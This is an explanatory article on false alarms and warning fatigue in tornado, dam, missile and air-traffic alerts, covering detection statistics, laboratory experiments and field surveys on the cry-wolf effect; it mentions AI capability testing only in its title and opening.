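# False alarms and warning fatigue: tornado, earthquake and missile alerts, and alerts about AI capabilities

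## What counts as a false alarm, and how are errors measured?

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur in the place and time the warning covered. All systems that warn of danger produce some, including those for tornadoes, earthquakes and missiles, and the companies and governments that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities face the same problem. A system that issues warnings on slight evidence will catch more of the real dangers but also raise more false alarms, and people who have taken shelter for nothing may be slower to do it again.

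The US National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, a dataset from its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) put the share of false alarms at 74% over the preceding five years. At that rate, more than 2,000 warnings a year are false alarms, meaning that no tornado is confirmed in the area and period the warning covers. The service also misses tornadoes. Brooks and Correia (2018) found in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that half of all US tornadoes in 2016 touched down before any warning was issued. If forecasters tried to reduce false alarms using the same radar and science, they would miss even more tornadoes.

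### The two-by-two table

A yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes. The table below counts them for an imaginary detector that could sound an alarm on 100,000 occasions. A real event follows on 100 of those occasions. The detector sounds an alarm on 90% of those 100 occasions and on 1% of the rest.

| | Event occurs | No event occurs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: 90 | False alarm: 999 | 1,089 |
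| **No warning** | Missed event: 10 | Correct silence: 98,901 | 98,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Most discussions of accuracy rest on three fractions from this table:

- Probability of detection (also called sensitivity) = hits ÷ (hits + missed events) = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%
- False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 999 ÷ 1,089 = about 92%
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) = 999 ÷ 99,900 = 1%

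The false alarm ratio divides the number of false alarms by the number of warnings, while the false alarm rate divides it by the number of cases in which conditions were harmless. Here the ratio is 92% and the rate is 1%. Someone who has just heard the siren wants the ratio, because it is the chance that this warning is false. An engineer would use the rate to measure how often harmless conditions trigger the device.

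People often confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio, and experts do too. In *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), Barnes and colleagues corrected an earlier article in which they had written "rate" when they meant "ratio". They also surveyed the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The abbreviation FAR adds to the confusion because it fits both terms. The weather service uses it for the ratio, while a National Academies account of how psychologists measure perception uses it for the rate. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) called the tornado measure a "False Alarm Rate" in a 2003 audit, but the department's 2025 evaluation calls it a ratio.

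Barnes and colleagues suggested calling the rate "probability of false detection" and the ratio "probability of false alarm", but engineers already use "probability of false alarm" for the rate. Cazares (2015) does this in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a guide for managers of military and homeland security equipment, and uses "false alarm rate" for a third quantity, the number of false alarms per hour, per square kilometre or per metre of road. Readers can best tell which quantity a paper means by checking the denominator.

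### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

The detector in the table is good by most standards, but eleven of every twelve warnings it gives are false. This is because the base rate, the share of all possible warning occasions on which the event actually occurs, is only one in a thousand. At that rate, 1% of the non-events is far more than 90% of the events. If the base rate were one in ten, the same detector would produce 9,000 hits and 900 false alarms, and its false alarm ratio would fall from 92% to 9%.

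The general relation is short enough to write down:

false alarms per hit = (false alarm rate ÷ probability of detection) × (non-events ÷ events)

For the detector above, this gives (0.01 ÷ 0.90) × 999, or about 11 false alarms per hit. To get one false alarm per hit, so that half of all warnings were true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. For much rarer dangers, the required rate is far lower.

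Cazares uses a similar case, an imaginary air cargo scanner, to explain why equipment that passes its tests can disappoint the people who use it. The scanner detects 90% of the bombs and sounds an alarm on 5% of the harmless items. If 100 of 10,100 items contain bombs, it gives 590 alarms, of which only 90, or 15%, are real. The developers consider this a strong detector, but the operators find that more than five in six alarms are false, and some operators of such machines have ignored them or switched them off. An item that passes without an alarm is very likely to be safe, since only 10 of the 9,510 such items contain a bomb.

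Her remedy is a second detector that examines only the items that set off the first. In her example, it catches 88 of the remaining 90 bombs and sounds on 25 of the 500 harmless items. Its false alarm rate is 5%, the same as the first detector's, but now 78% of final alarms are real. Much of the gain comes from the higher base rate, since bombs make up 15% of the items the second detector examines, compared with 1% of those the first examined. The drawback is that two more bombs are missed. The arithmetic also assumes that whatever fooled the first detector does not reliably fool the second, which may well be untrue if both work on the same principle.

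### Counting with real warnings

Filling in the table is harder for tornadoes than for an imaginary scanner, partly because rules differ on whether a late warning counts as a hit. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commerce Department, describes a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 that was on the ground for 16 minutes. The warning came seven minutes after touchdown. The official rule before October 2007 would have counted this as a hit, because the tornado was still on the ground when the warning was issued. Brooks and Correia, who count only warnings issued in advance, would call it a miss. The present official measure divides each tornado into one-minute segments and gives credit for the share that a warning covered, so the Dallas tornado earns a little over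 half a hit. The choice of rule also changes the overall probability of detection, which for 2016 is 50% if only advance warnings count and 64% if late ones count too.

Whether a warning counts as a false alarm depends on what people can confirm afterwards. The weather service compares its tornado warnings with storm spotters' reports and damage surveys, but a weak tornado in a sparsely populated area may go unreported and leave no damage to survey. A student project in the National Weather Center's 2025 summer programme, NWC REU (2025), found fewer false alarms in densely populated areas than in sparsely populated ones, which it presented as evidence that population density influences forecasters' decisions. Unseen tornadoes could produce the same pattern, because some correct warnings in sparsely populated areas would be recorded as false alarms.

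Correct silences are the biggest problem, because nobody knows how to count the times a tornado did not happen. Cazares raises the same difficulty for a device that detects bombs buried in a road, whose silence over an empty stretch could be counted once per metre or once per centimetre. Brooks and Correia get round it by assuming that a tornado occurs in one in ten of the situations in which a forecaster considers a warning. They call the value arbitrary, though they think it unlikely to be as low as one in twenty or as high as one in five. The assumption strongly affects the false alarm rate. If forecasters detect 70% of tornadoes and three in four of their warnings are false, the rate is about 23% assuming one in ten, but about 11% assuming one in twenty. The false alarm ratio can be calculated without this assumption, because it uses only the warnings that went out.

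### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise from how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. A single accuracy score combines the two. Ian Mason brought the theory's main diagram into meteorology in the early 1980s, building on the work of John Swets (Glahn 2004).

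Suppose a forecaster could sum up everything known about a storm in one number, the weight of evidence for a tornado. Storms that are about to produce tornadoes tend to have higher numbers than other storms, but the two groups overlap. The forecaster picks an alert threshold and warns whenever a storm's number exceeds it. Because of the overlap, some harmless storms will be above the threshold and some storms that produce tornadoes will be below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed tornadoes, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the forecaster needs evidence that separates the two groups more clearly, which might come from better radar or a better understanding of storms. The usual measure of that separation is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations.

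The table below shows this calculation for two bell curves of equal width, assuming a tornado occurs in one case out of ten. The first row is close to the figures for US tornado warnings around 2011.

| | Probability of detection | False alarm rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.25, lower threshold | 70% | 23% | 75% |
| d′ = 1.25, higher threshold | 50% | 11% | 66% |
| d′ = 2, a better detector | 80% | 12% | 58% |

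Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm ratio by nine percentage points and the detection rate by twenty. Brooks and Correia derive a similar trade-off for the actual service, where detection falls about twice as fast as the false alarm ratio when that ratio is near 75%.

Both kinds of change show up in their record of warnings from 1986 to 2016. In the early 1990s forecasters got better at telling the two groups of storms apart, most likely because the service installed Doppler radar. In the late 1990s they seem to have lowered their threshold for issuing a warning, and detection rose sharply while false alarms grew little. The pattern reversed in 2012. The share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016, the false alarm ratio also fell, and estimated skill did not change. Brooks and Correia read this as a higher threshold, adopted after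 the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011 had led to calls for fewer false alarms. Part of the drop came from cutting the default warning length from 45 minutes to 30. But warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had faced no such calls, showed little or no change in 2012, which makes the explanation more convincing.

The service's official targets are a false alarm ratio of at most 71% and a probability of detection of at least 72%. Bewley and colleagues found that it had met the false alarm target in 9 of the 12 years since 2011 and the detection target in none. They could not establish the cause and point to Brooks and Correia's account. Misses still draw complaints. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, Gerard (2026), a meteorologist who spent much of his career in the agency, lists among recent failures a storm near San Mateo, New Mexico, that had no warning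 in effect when radar showed what looked like tornado debris.

The threshold for issuing a warning can shift within one afternoon. *Examining Subdaily Tornado Warning Performance and Associated Environmental Characteristics* (2021) reports that, on days with tornadoes, more than half of the false alarms come after the last tornado has ended, and that false alarms are twice as likely then as before the first tornado forms. The paper suggests that forecasters want more evidence for the first warning of the day than for later ones. Signal detection theory describes this behaviour but doesn't determine the right threshold, which depends on how damaging each kind of error is. The Australian research centre CAWCR notes that many false alarms can be justified when misses are very damaging.

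### Kinds of false alarm

The weather service counts a warning as false if no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in force. This definition covers different kinds of failure. In the simplest kind, the forecast was wrong because the storm rotated on radar but produced no tornado.

A close call is a warning about a real danger that gets the place or time slightly wrong. Under the official definitions, if a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area, the warning counts as a false alarm and, unless another warning covered it, the tornado counts as a missed event. One nearly correct forecast is then recorded as two errors. *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), which Barnes and colleagues later corrected, argued that the two-by-two table is too crude for such cases and that close calls should have their own category. The argument is strong if the concern is credibility,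 because a family that takes shelter and then finds the next neighbourhood in ruins is unlikely to have learned to distrust the siren. However, people differ widely in what they call a false alarm.

An alert that covers too wide an area can count as a success even if most people who received it saw nothing. One tornado anywhere in the warned area verifies the warning for everyone in it, so the official false alarm ratio of about three in four understates how often a household takes shelter and later finds that nothing came near. Until October 2007 the National Weather Service warned whole counties; since then it has warned a smaller area around the storm's likely track.

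An accidental activation is a false alarm caused by human or equipment error, without any forecast, such as the missile alert sent across Hawaii in January 2018. Signal detection theory's trade-off between false alarms and missed events does not apply here. Requiring more evidence of a missile would not stop someone from sending an alert by mistake, but better-designed controls and procedures can prevent such errors without causing more missed events.

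### The cry-wolf effect and warning fatigue

Repeated warnings may weaken people's responses through the cry-wolf effect or through warning fatigue, which have different causes, though the terms are often used as synonyms. The cry-wolf effect is a weaker response to a warning because earlier warnings were false. Warning fatigue is a weaker response caused by the number of warnings, whether true or false. A town that received ten warnings in a month, each followed by a tornado, could develop warning fatigue but not the cry-wolf effect, because none of the warnings was false. If a town had only two warnings in ten years and both were false, people there might show the cry-wolf effect, but two warnings would be very unlikely to tire them.

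The cry-wolf effect and fatigue also have different remedies. Forecasts that turned false alarms into hits without changing the number of warnings should reduce the cry-wolf effect but not fatigue. Smaller warning areas should reduce both, since each household would hear fewer warnings and fewer that are false for that household. The two effects are hard to tell apart in field studies. Where three warnings in four are false, a county with many warnings also has many false ones. If its residents respond less, a researcher has to compare the county with places that had as many warnings but a different false alarm ratio before blaming the false alarms.

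## Why would repeated false alarms weaken people's response?

After several false alarms, people may stop believing the source, or they may estimate how often the alarm is true and respond to it about that often. They may also stop noticing a signal they hear all the time, or switch it off. Psychologists have studied false alarms in laboratories since the 1980s, mostly with students and small sums of money. They usually find a cry-wolf effect, but it is small in the experiments closest to weather warnings, and a study of working air traffic controllers found none.

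### Lost credibility

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, began the modern study of false alarms with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He warned volunteers that they were about to receive a painful electric shock, then cancelled the shock. Every false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to a summary in the science magazine Nautilus. In some experiments, volunteers received three successive warnings over the three minutes before the shock and could protect themselves at any point in that time. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz then designed another experiment to separate the effect of false alarms on fear from their effect on protective behaviour. The distinction matters because someone who has become less frightened may still take precautions.

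Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people downstream of a 200-foot dam, is an example of an alarm losing credibility outside a laboratory. In July 2020 a siren and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and families fled until word spread that a crew working on the system had set it off by accident. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming.

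These accounts are anecdotal, and the same events made some people more careful: the director of the town's senior centre said that her staff now understood the evacuation plan better. But Carnation helps to separate two beliefs that a false alarm might change. An accidental activation gave residents a reason to think the siren unreliable, but no new reason to think the dam safe, because it was unrelated to the dam's condition. People may forgive a false alarm more easily if they can see why it happened, and LeClerc's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research linking the two.

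### Learning how often the alarm is true

People can also respond less without feeling let down by anyone. If three in four alarms have been false, a sensible person expects the next one to be false too and only has to decide whether it is still worth responding to.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tested how 138 students responded to unreliable alarms. The alarms interrupted the students during a main task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, depending on the condition. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, which psychologists call probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, these students answered roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

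Probability matching is usually a poor strategy. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true and that nobody can tell which. Someone who matches that rate by answering 25 at random will respond to about six of the real emergencies and miss the other nineteen. Whether to answer should depend on the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of acting on a warning divided by the loss that acting would prevent. When each alarm has a one in four chance of being true, it is best to answer every alarm if the ratio is a tenth and none if it is a half.

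People can also give up on good advice quickly. In one of LeClerc's experiments, a computer advised students who had to decide whether to salt icy roads. Its advice was designed to save them money in the long run, but almost 60% of its recommendations to apply salt were false alarms, and the students followed the advice for an average of only three rounds before abandoning it. Explaining how the computer arrived at its advice, and that following it would save money over time, made no difference.

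Experience may also distort people's estimates of the danger. LeClerc cites research in which people who had repeatedly experienced a chance event judged it less likely than people who had only read its probability. A long run of false alarms could therefore lead people to underestimate the danger, even if the evidence at the time justified every warning.

### Habituation and opting out

Warning fatigue could come from habituation, a weakening reaction to any signal that keeps coming. Carnation's siren doesn't fit a simple version of this idea well. It had sounded as a test every Wednesday at noon for decades, and local children learned to ignore it. Yet when it sounded on a Tuesday in 2020, people ran for their cars. They had learned to ignore the siren only at its usual time, and the spoken message left little doubt that this was not a test.

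Researchers have trouble separating habituation from the cry-wolf effect in experiments, as they do in field studies, because the simplest way to give people more false alarms also increases the total number of alarms they receive.

Opting out of a warning channel does more lasting damage than ignoring a single warning. US authorities sent more than 84,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts, the loud messages that reach every phone in an area, in the system's first ten years. The alerts cover severe weather, missing children and other emergencies, and local officials have different policies and thresholds for sending them. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, told Nautilus that someone who receives too many missing-person alerts might turn them off and then miss one about a deadly tornado. She was describing a danger, not a measured rate of opting out. This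 mechanism differs from the others because one agency's alerts can shrink another agency's audience, and because later improvements in accuracy can't bring back people who have opted out, since they no longer receive the warnings.

### What false alarms do when the alarm is silent

A good alarm is also useful when it is silent, because people can get on with other things. Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is staying at ease when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance. People can still trust the silence of an alarm that often sounds for nothing, as long as it never misses an event.

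Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a dial, and had to press a key when the dial left a permitted range. There were 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the dial went out of range in half of them. One group had no help. The other groups had a recorded voice that was supposed to speak when the dial went out of range:

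- For one group it was always right.
- For another it caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 44%.
- For the last group it gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

The researchers told the students in advance whether their aid would make errors, and of which kind.

False alarms made students much slower to respond to true ones. After a true alarm, those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. They were slower even than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms, which suggests that they were checking the dial before they acted. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

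When the aid was silent, students whose aid gave false alarms followed the target worse than students with the perfect aid did. This was surprising because their aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the dial while it was quiet. They seem to have kept looking at it anyway. A general loss of trust predicts this, but simple learning from the share of true alarms doesn't. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the whole system as error-prone. They also suggest that the false-alarm-prone aid interrupted students more often, since it spoke 72 times, compared with 40 times for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone one. The design doesn't separate these explanations. False alarms also don't always harm the other task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an experiment with student pilots, more false alerts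 lowered compliance but improved performance on the concurrent task.

### How large is the effect?

The laboratory work closest to weather warnings comes from the University of Washington. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked whether a forecaster could win back trust by raising the alert threshold. According to LeClerc's thesis, the 354 students in the analysis played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of virtual money, and failing to salt on a night that froze cost $5,000. The cost-loss ratio was 20%, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

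A computer advised the students to apply or withhold salt, and its threshold differed between groups. Half of the groups also saw the probability of freezing. The compliance score in the table compares how often students acted in line with the advice with how often students without advice made the same choices, so 1.00 means the advice had no influence. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
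|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% added nine false alarms, and students in the 10% groups complied less and made worse decisions, which is a modest cry-wolf effect. LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to follow warnings (quoted in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, 2015). A forecaster worried about credibility might raise the threshold, but raising it from 20% to 30% had no detectable effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

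Adding the probability worked better than raising the threshold. At the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991. Raising the threshold to 30% instead reduced that cost only to $1,033, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Adding the probability may have worked better because a student who reads "30% chance of freezing" before a mild night has no reason to feel misled. But showing probabilities can make people take fewer precautions against unlikely, severe dangers. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was only about 17% to 23% but salting was still worth the money, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast.

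Compliance fell sharply at the 40% threshold, even though that computer gave the fewest false alarms. LeClerc suggests that its missed freezes discouraged people from following its advice. The compliance score also counts whether students followed advice not to salt, which this computer gave on 45 nights, 11 of which had freezes. Some students who ignored that advice may have been salting to be safe. Averaged over the groups with and without probabilities, trust rose steadily as false alarms fell, and was highest at the 40% threshold, where compliance was lowest. Surveys of trust in a warning service may therefore be a poor guide to how people will respond.

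*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) measured the effects of false alarms and misses separately in an online experiment with 2,000 UK residents. Participants received 500 points, worth £5, at the start of each of ten simulated seasons. Anyone without protection would lose all their points if the season was extreme. Participants saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and stated the most they would pay for protection. They then learned whether the season had been extreme.

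For nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts. Another received forecasts that exaggerated the risk and gave a false alarm in 48% of seasons, and a third received forecasts that understated the risk and missed an event in 47% of seasons. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast, and the researchers compared what people offered to pay.

| Forecasts in seasons 1–9 | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
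|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to misses | 349 points | 202 points |

The false alarms cut spending after a warning by about 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation. This is a small effect for a large difference in accuracy, since 58% of the warnings that the false-alarm group had seen were false, compared with about 25% in the accurate group. Part of the effect could be warning fatigue, because the false-alarm group was warned more often, in 83% of seasons compared with 51%. Unlike Dixon and colleagues, the researchers found no sign that false alarms changed behaviour when no warning was given.

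Misses made people spend more whether or not there was a warning, although Hembach-Stunden and colleagues had expected misses to make people distrust warnings and spend less after a warning. They suggest that false alarms lead people to doubt the warning itself, while misses lead them to conclude that all the forecasts understate the danger.

False alarms in the first three seasons reduced later spending about as much as recent ones did, so the damage did not fade. When no warning was issued, however, recent misses affected spending more than old ones. The forecast probability mattered more than the group's history. People who had seen many false alarms still offered more when the stated chance of an extreme season was higher, and their offers rose at about the same rate as those of people with accurate forecasts. After many misses, people who received a warning took less notice of the stated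 probability, and so were more likely to overspend on a modest risk.

### Air traffic controllers and nurses

Professionals hear far more alarms than the public and can't easily opt out of them. The best test of the cry-wolf effect among professionals found no evidence of it. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. The alerts came from five air traffic facilities, and 47% were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true alerts more slowly or less often, and they did not let more aircraft come too close.

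The share of false alerts was about the same as in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, where it made students four times slower. The most likely reason for the difference is that controllers were not depending on the alert. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft. The result is reassuring about everyday work, but it is weaker evidence about the rare occasion when a controller has overlooked a conflict and the alert is the only warning. With only five facilities to compare, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

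Other air traffic control alerts have worse records. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of US conflict alerts for en-route aircraft were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an en-route aircraft was too low. They based the estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so they may have counted a real alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from eleven months in West African airspace and judged all but two to be false, so a controller who matched their response rate to the share of real alerts would respond to about one in 158.

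Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue. Repeated false alarms in intensive care units can cause it among nurses and put patients at risk, Nautilus reports. The term covers both the cry-wolf effect and warning fatigue. Nurses may be more exposed to both than controllers, who can see the aircraft on their screens. A nurse who is busy with one patient may have to rely on the alarm alone for another.

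### What transfers poorly from the laboratory

Laboratory participants get a lot of practice quickly. LeClerc's students went through 60 simulated winter nights in one sitting, and participants in the study by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues went through ten seasons in about ten minutes. They also always learned the outcome immediately. A family that shelters from a tornado may wait months for the next warning and may never find out how close the storm came. Both differences make it easier to learn an alarm's reliability in the laboratory than at home, so the experiments may exaggerate how fast people adjust. And when false alarms from the first few rounds still matter in the tenth, that shows the effect lasts for minutes, but not that it lasts for years.

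The small stakes in these experiments are harder to allow for. LeClerc's students could win a few dollars, and the UK participants earned about £5 each on average. People whose lives are at risk may put up with many more false alarms, and LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. But evacuating is also a much greater burden than losing a few points on a screen, which could make people less tolerant of false alarms.

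Danger was also common in the experiments. The dial failed in half of the trials and the roads froze on almost a third of the nights, so participants saw many true alarms as well as false ones. The experiments did not reproduce the normal situation for the rarest disasters, in which people hear only false alarms. The people of Carnation, for example, have heard eight false alarms and no true one.

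Finally, participants decided alone, using only the forecast or the dial. In a real emergency people look outside, ring a relative or watch what the neighbours do, which disaster researchers call milling. When Carnation's siren first sounded, the mayor, who was out of town, phoned the town treasurer to ask whether it was real. The director of the senior centre decided to leave after seeing city workers get into their cars. When people can check, those who doubt an alarm may respond late rather than not at all, like the students who looked at the dial before pressing the key. A few minutes' delay matters little when a hurricane is two days away, but it can use up all the time a tornado warning gives.

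## Do false tornado warnings make people less likely to take shelter?

False tornado warnings probably make people somewhat less likely to take shelter, but field studies have had mixed results. Tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of warnings have been false, and one survey found that residents of such areas took less protective action. A set of larger surveys in the southeastern United States found no such link. A review by Trainor and colleagues reported that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had also found no cry-wolf effect.

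### Casualties where false alarms are common

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), tested whether tornadoes harm more people in areas with many false alarms than similar tornadoes do elsewhere, as they should if false alarms discourage sheltering. The study covered US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and used regression, which estimates the influence of one factor while holding others constant. When an area's false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. Simmons and Sutter calculated the ratio over several sizes of area and several lengths of time, and found the effect each time. The national ratio fell during those years, and they estimated that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%.

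Simmons has since said that reducing false alarms has merit despite the risk of missing tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

Cho and Kurdzo (2019) found the same pattern while estimating how many casualties better weather radar could prevent. They used tornadoes from 1998 to 2017 and counted deaths and injuries together. With rounded coefficients, their equation is:

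ln(expected casualties) = 0.30 × ln(people in the tornado's path) + 6.29 × ln(the tornado's energy per unit of area) + 1.48 × (share of those people in mobile homes) + 0.58 × (false alarm ratio) − 0.82 × (1 with a warning, 0 without) − 70.3

Because the left side is a logarithm, adding to the right side multiplies the number of casualties. A false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher adds 0.058 to the right side, which means about 6% more casualties. A relationship this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0003). The coefficient was about the same, at 0.62, when Cho and Kurdzo used only tornadoes from October 2007 onwards. Those tornadoes all came after Simmons and Sutter's data ended, so the pattern has now appeared in two separate sets of tornadoes.

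The effect of false alarms is small compared with the benefit of a warning, which is associated with 55% fewer casualties in the same model. Taken literally, the model predicts that a tornado with a warning will harm fewer people than one without, even in an area where every previous warning was false. No real area has a false alarm rate that high.

Poor memory and the wish to sound sensible can distort survey answers but not casualty records. But the records don't show who took shelter, so the cry-wolf effect is only one possible explanation. Cho and Kurdzo consider it the likely one. They note that the false alarm ratio varies with the time of day, and that earlier research had linked casualties to the time of day and the season. They left out time of day and season because their model of radar benefits did not vary with time. An area with many night-time storms might have a high ratio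 and many casualties simply because tornadoes are harder to see in the dark and people are asleep.

The ratio in their model is also a rough measure of what people had experienced. They seem to have averaged it over the whole period before or after October 2007, when the weather service changed how it drew warning areas. If so, it includes false alarms that came after a given tornado and couldn't have affected how anyone responded to it.

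### What people did after a warning

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 places within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning to ask what people had done, and 804 people completed the survey. For each county, the researchers averaged the false alarm ratio over the three years up to the event. They then used logistic regression to estimate how this ratio and other factors changed the odds that a person had taken any protective action.

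The coefficient for the county's false-alarm ratio was −0.020 per percentage point (p = 0.003), so people in counties with higher ratios did less in response to warnings. A second regression separated sheltering from milder steps, such as looking for information or protecting property. The coefficient for sheltering was −0.049 (p < 0.001). The table converts these coefficients into odds and compares them with the odds for two household features.

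| Difference between respondents | Odds of any protective action | Odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| County's false alarm ratio 10 points higher | 18% lower | 39% lower |
| No family emergency plan | 54% lower | 64% lower |
| No children at home | 59% lower | No clear difference |

The first figure implies that if half the people in one county took some action, about 45% would do so in a similar county with a false alarm ratio 10 points higher. Having a family emergency plan raised the odds of taking action by as much as a ratio 38 points lower.

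Trainor and colleagues described this as the first direct quantitative evidence of a link between the false alarm ratio and protective behaviour, but they urged "significant caution". One reason for caution is that everyone in a county has the same ratio, so the survey covers at most 17 different ratios, however many people answered. The published analysis does not appear to account for this, and if it doesn't, the result is less certain than it looks.

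The analysis also leaves out how dangerous each storm was. Three of the 17 events included a tornado rated EF4, the second-highest rating on the Enhanced Fujita scale, while two others were false alarms. People near an EF4 tornado had more reason to shelter than people who saw nothing, regardless of earlier false alarms. With so few places, a few violent tornadoes in counties with low ratios could have produced the whole result. Another event was a tornado that struck the Bronx without a warning, so the 17 people surveyed there had no warning to respond to.

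The sample was not very representative either. Only 11% of the households on the calling list took part, all by landline, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in the counties. Judging by the paper's fit statistics, the main regression used only about 370 of the 804 respondents, probably because the others left at least one question unanswered.

In contrast, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. The study used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The number of warnings issued in a county did not predict protective action either, which is evidence against warning fatigue as well as the cry-wolf effect. The paper concludes that concerns about false alarms making the public complacent "may be overblown".

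Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county. Those who thought the ratio was high were more likely to take protective action, but so were those who thought warnings were accurate. These results are hard to reconcile, because a warning system with more false alarms is less accurate. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, or people keenly interested in the weather may have given high answers to both. So the result for the perceived ratio is poor evidence that false alarms encourage sheltering. The result for the actual ratio is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on what respondents thought a false alarm was.

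*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to choose protective action when asked about a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with records of warnings and tornadoes, and found that people's views of the system's accuracy partly reflected what had happened where they lived, along with their knowledge and demographic characteristics.

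The cry-wolf effect would produce this sequence, but a single survey can't establish which step comes first. People who distrust the weather service for other reasons may be more likely to notice and remember its errors. Trainor and colleagues recognise this problem in their own data, in which people who trusted local forecasters reported fewer false alarms. Hypothetical warnings are also a weak test, because people can easily say they would shelter from an imaginary tornado. The findings are mixed even for intentions. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 study by Lindell and colleagues that found no effect of false alarms on whether people intended to shelter.

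### What people mean by a false alarm

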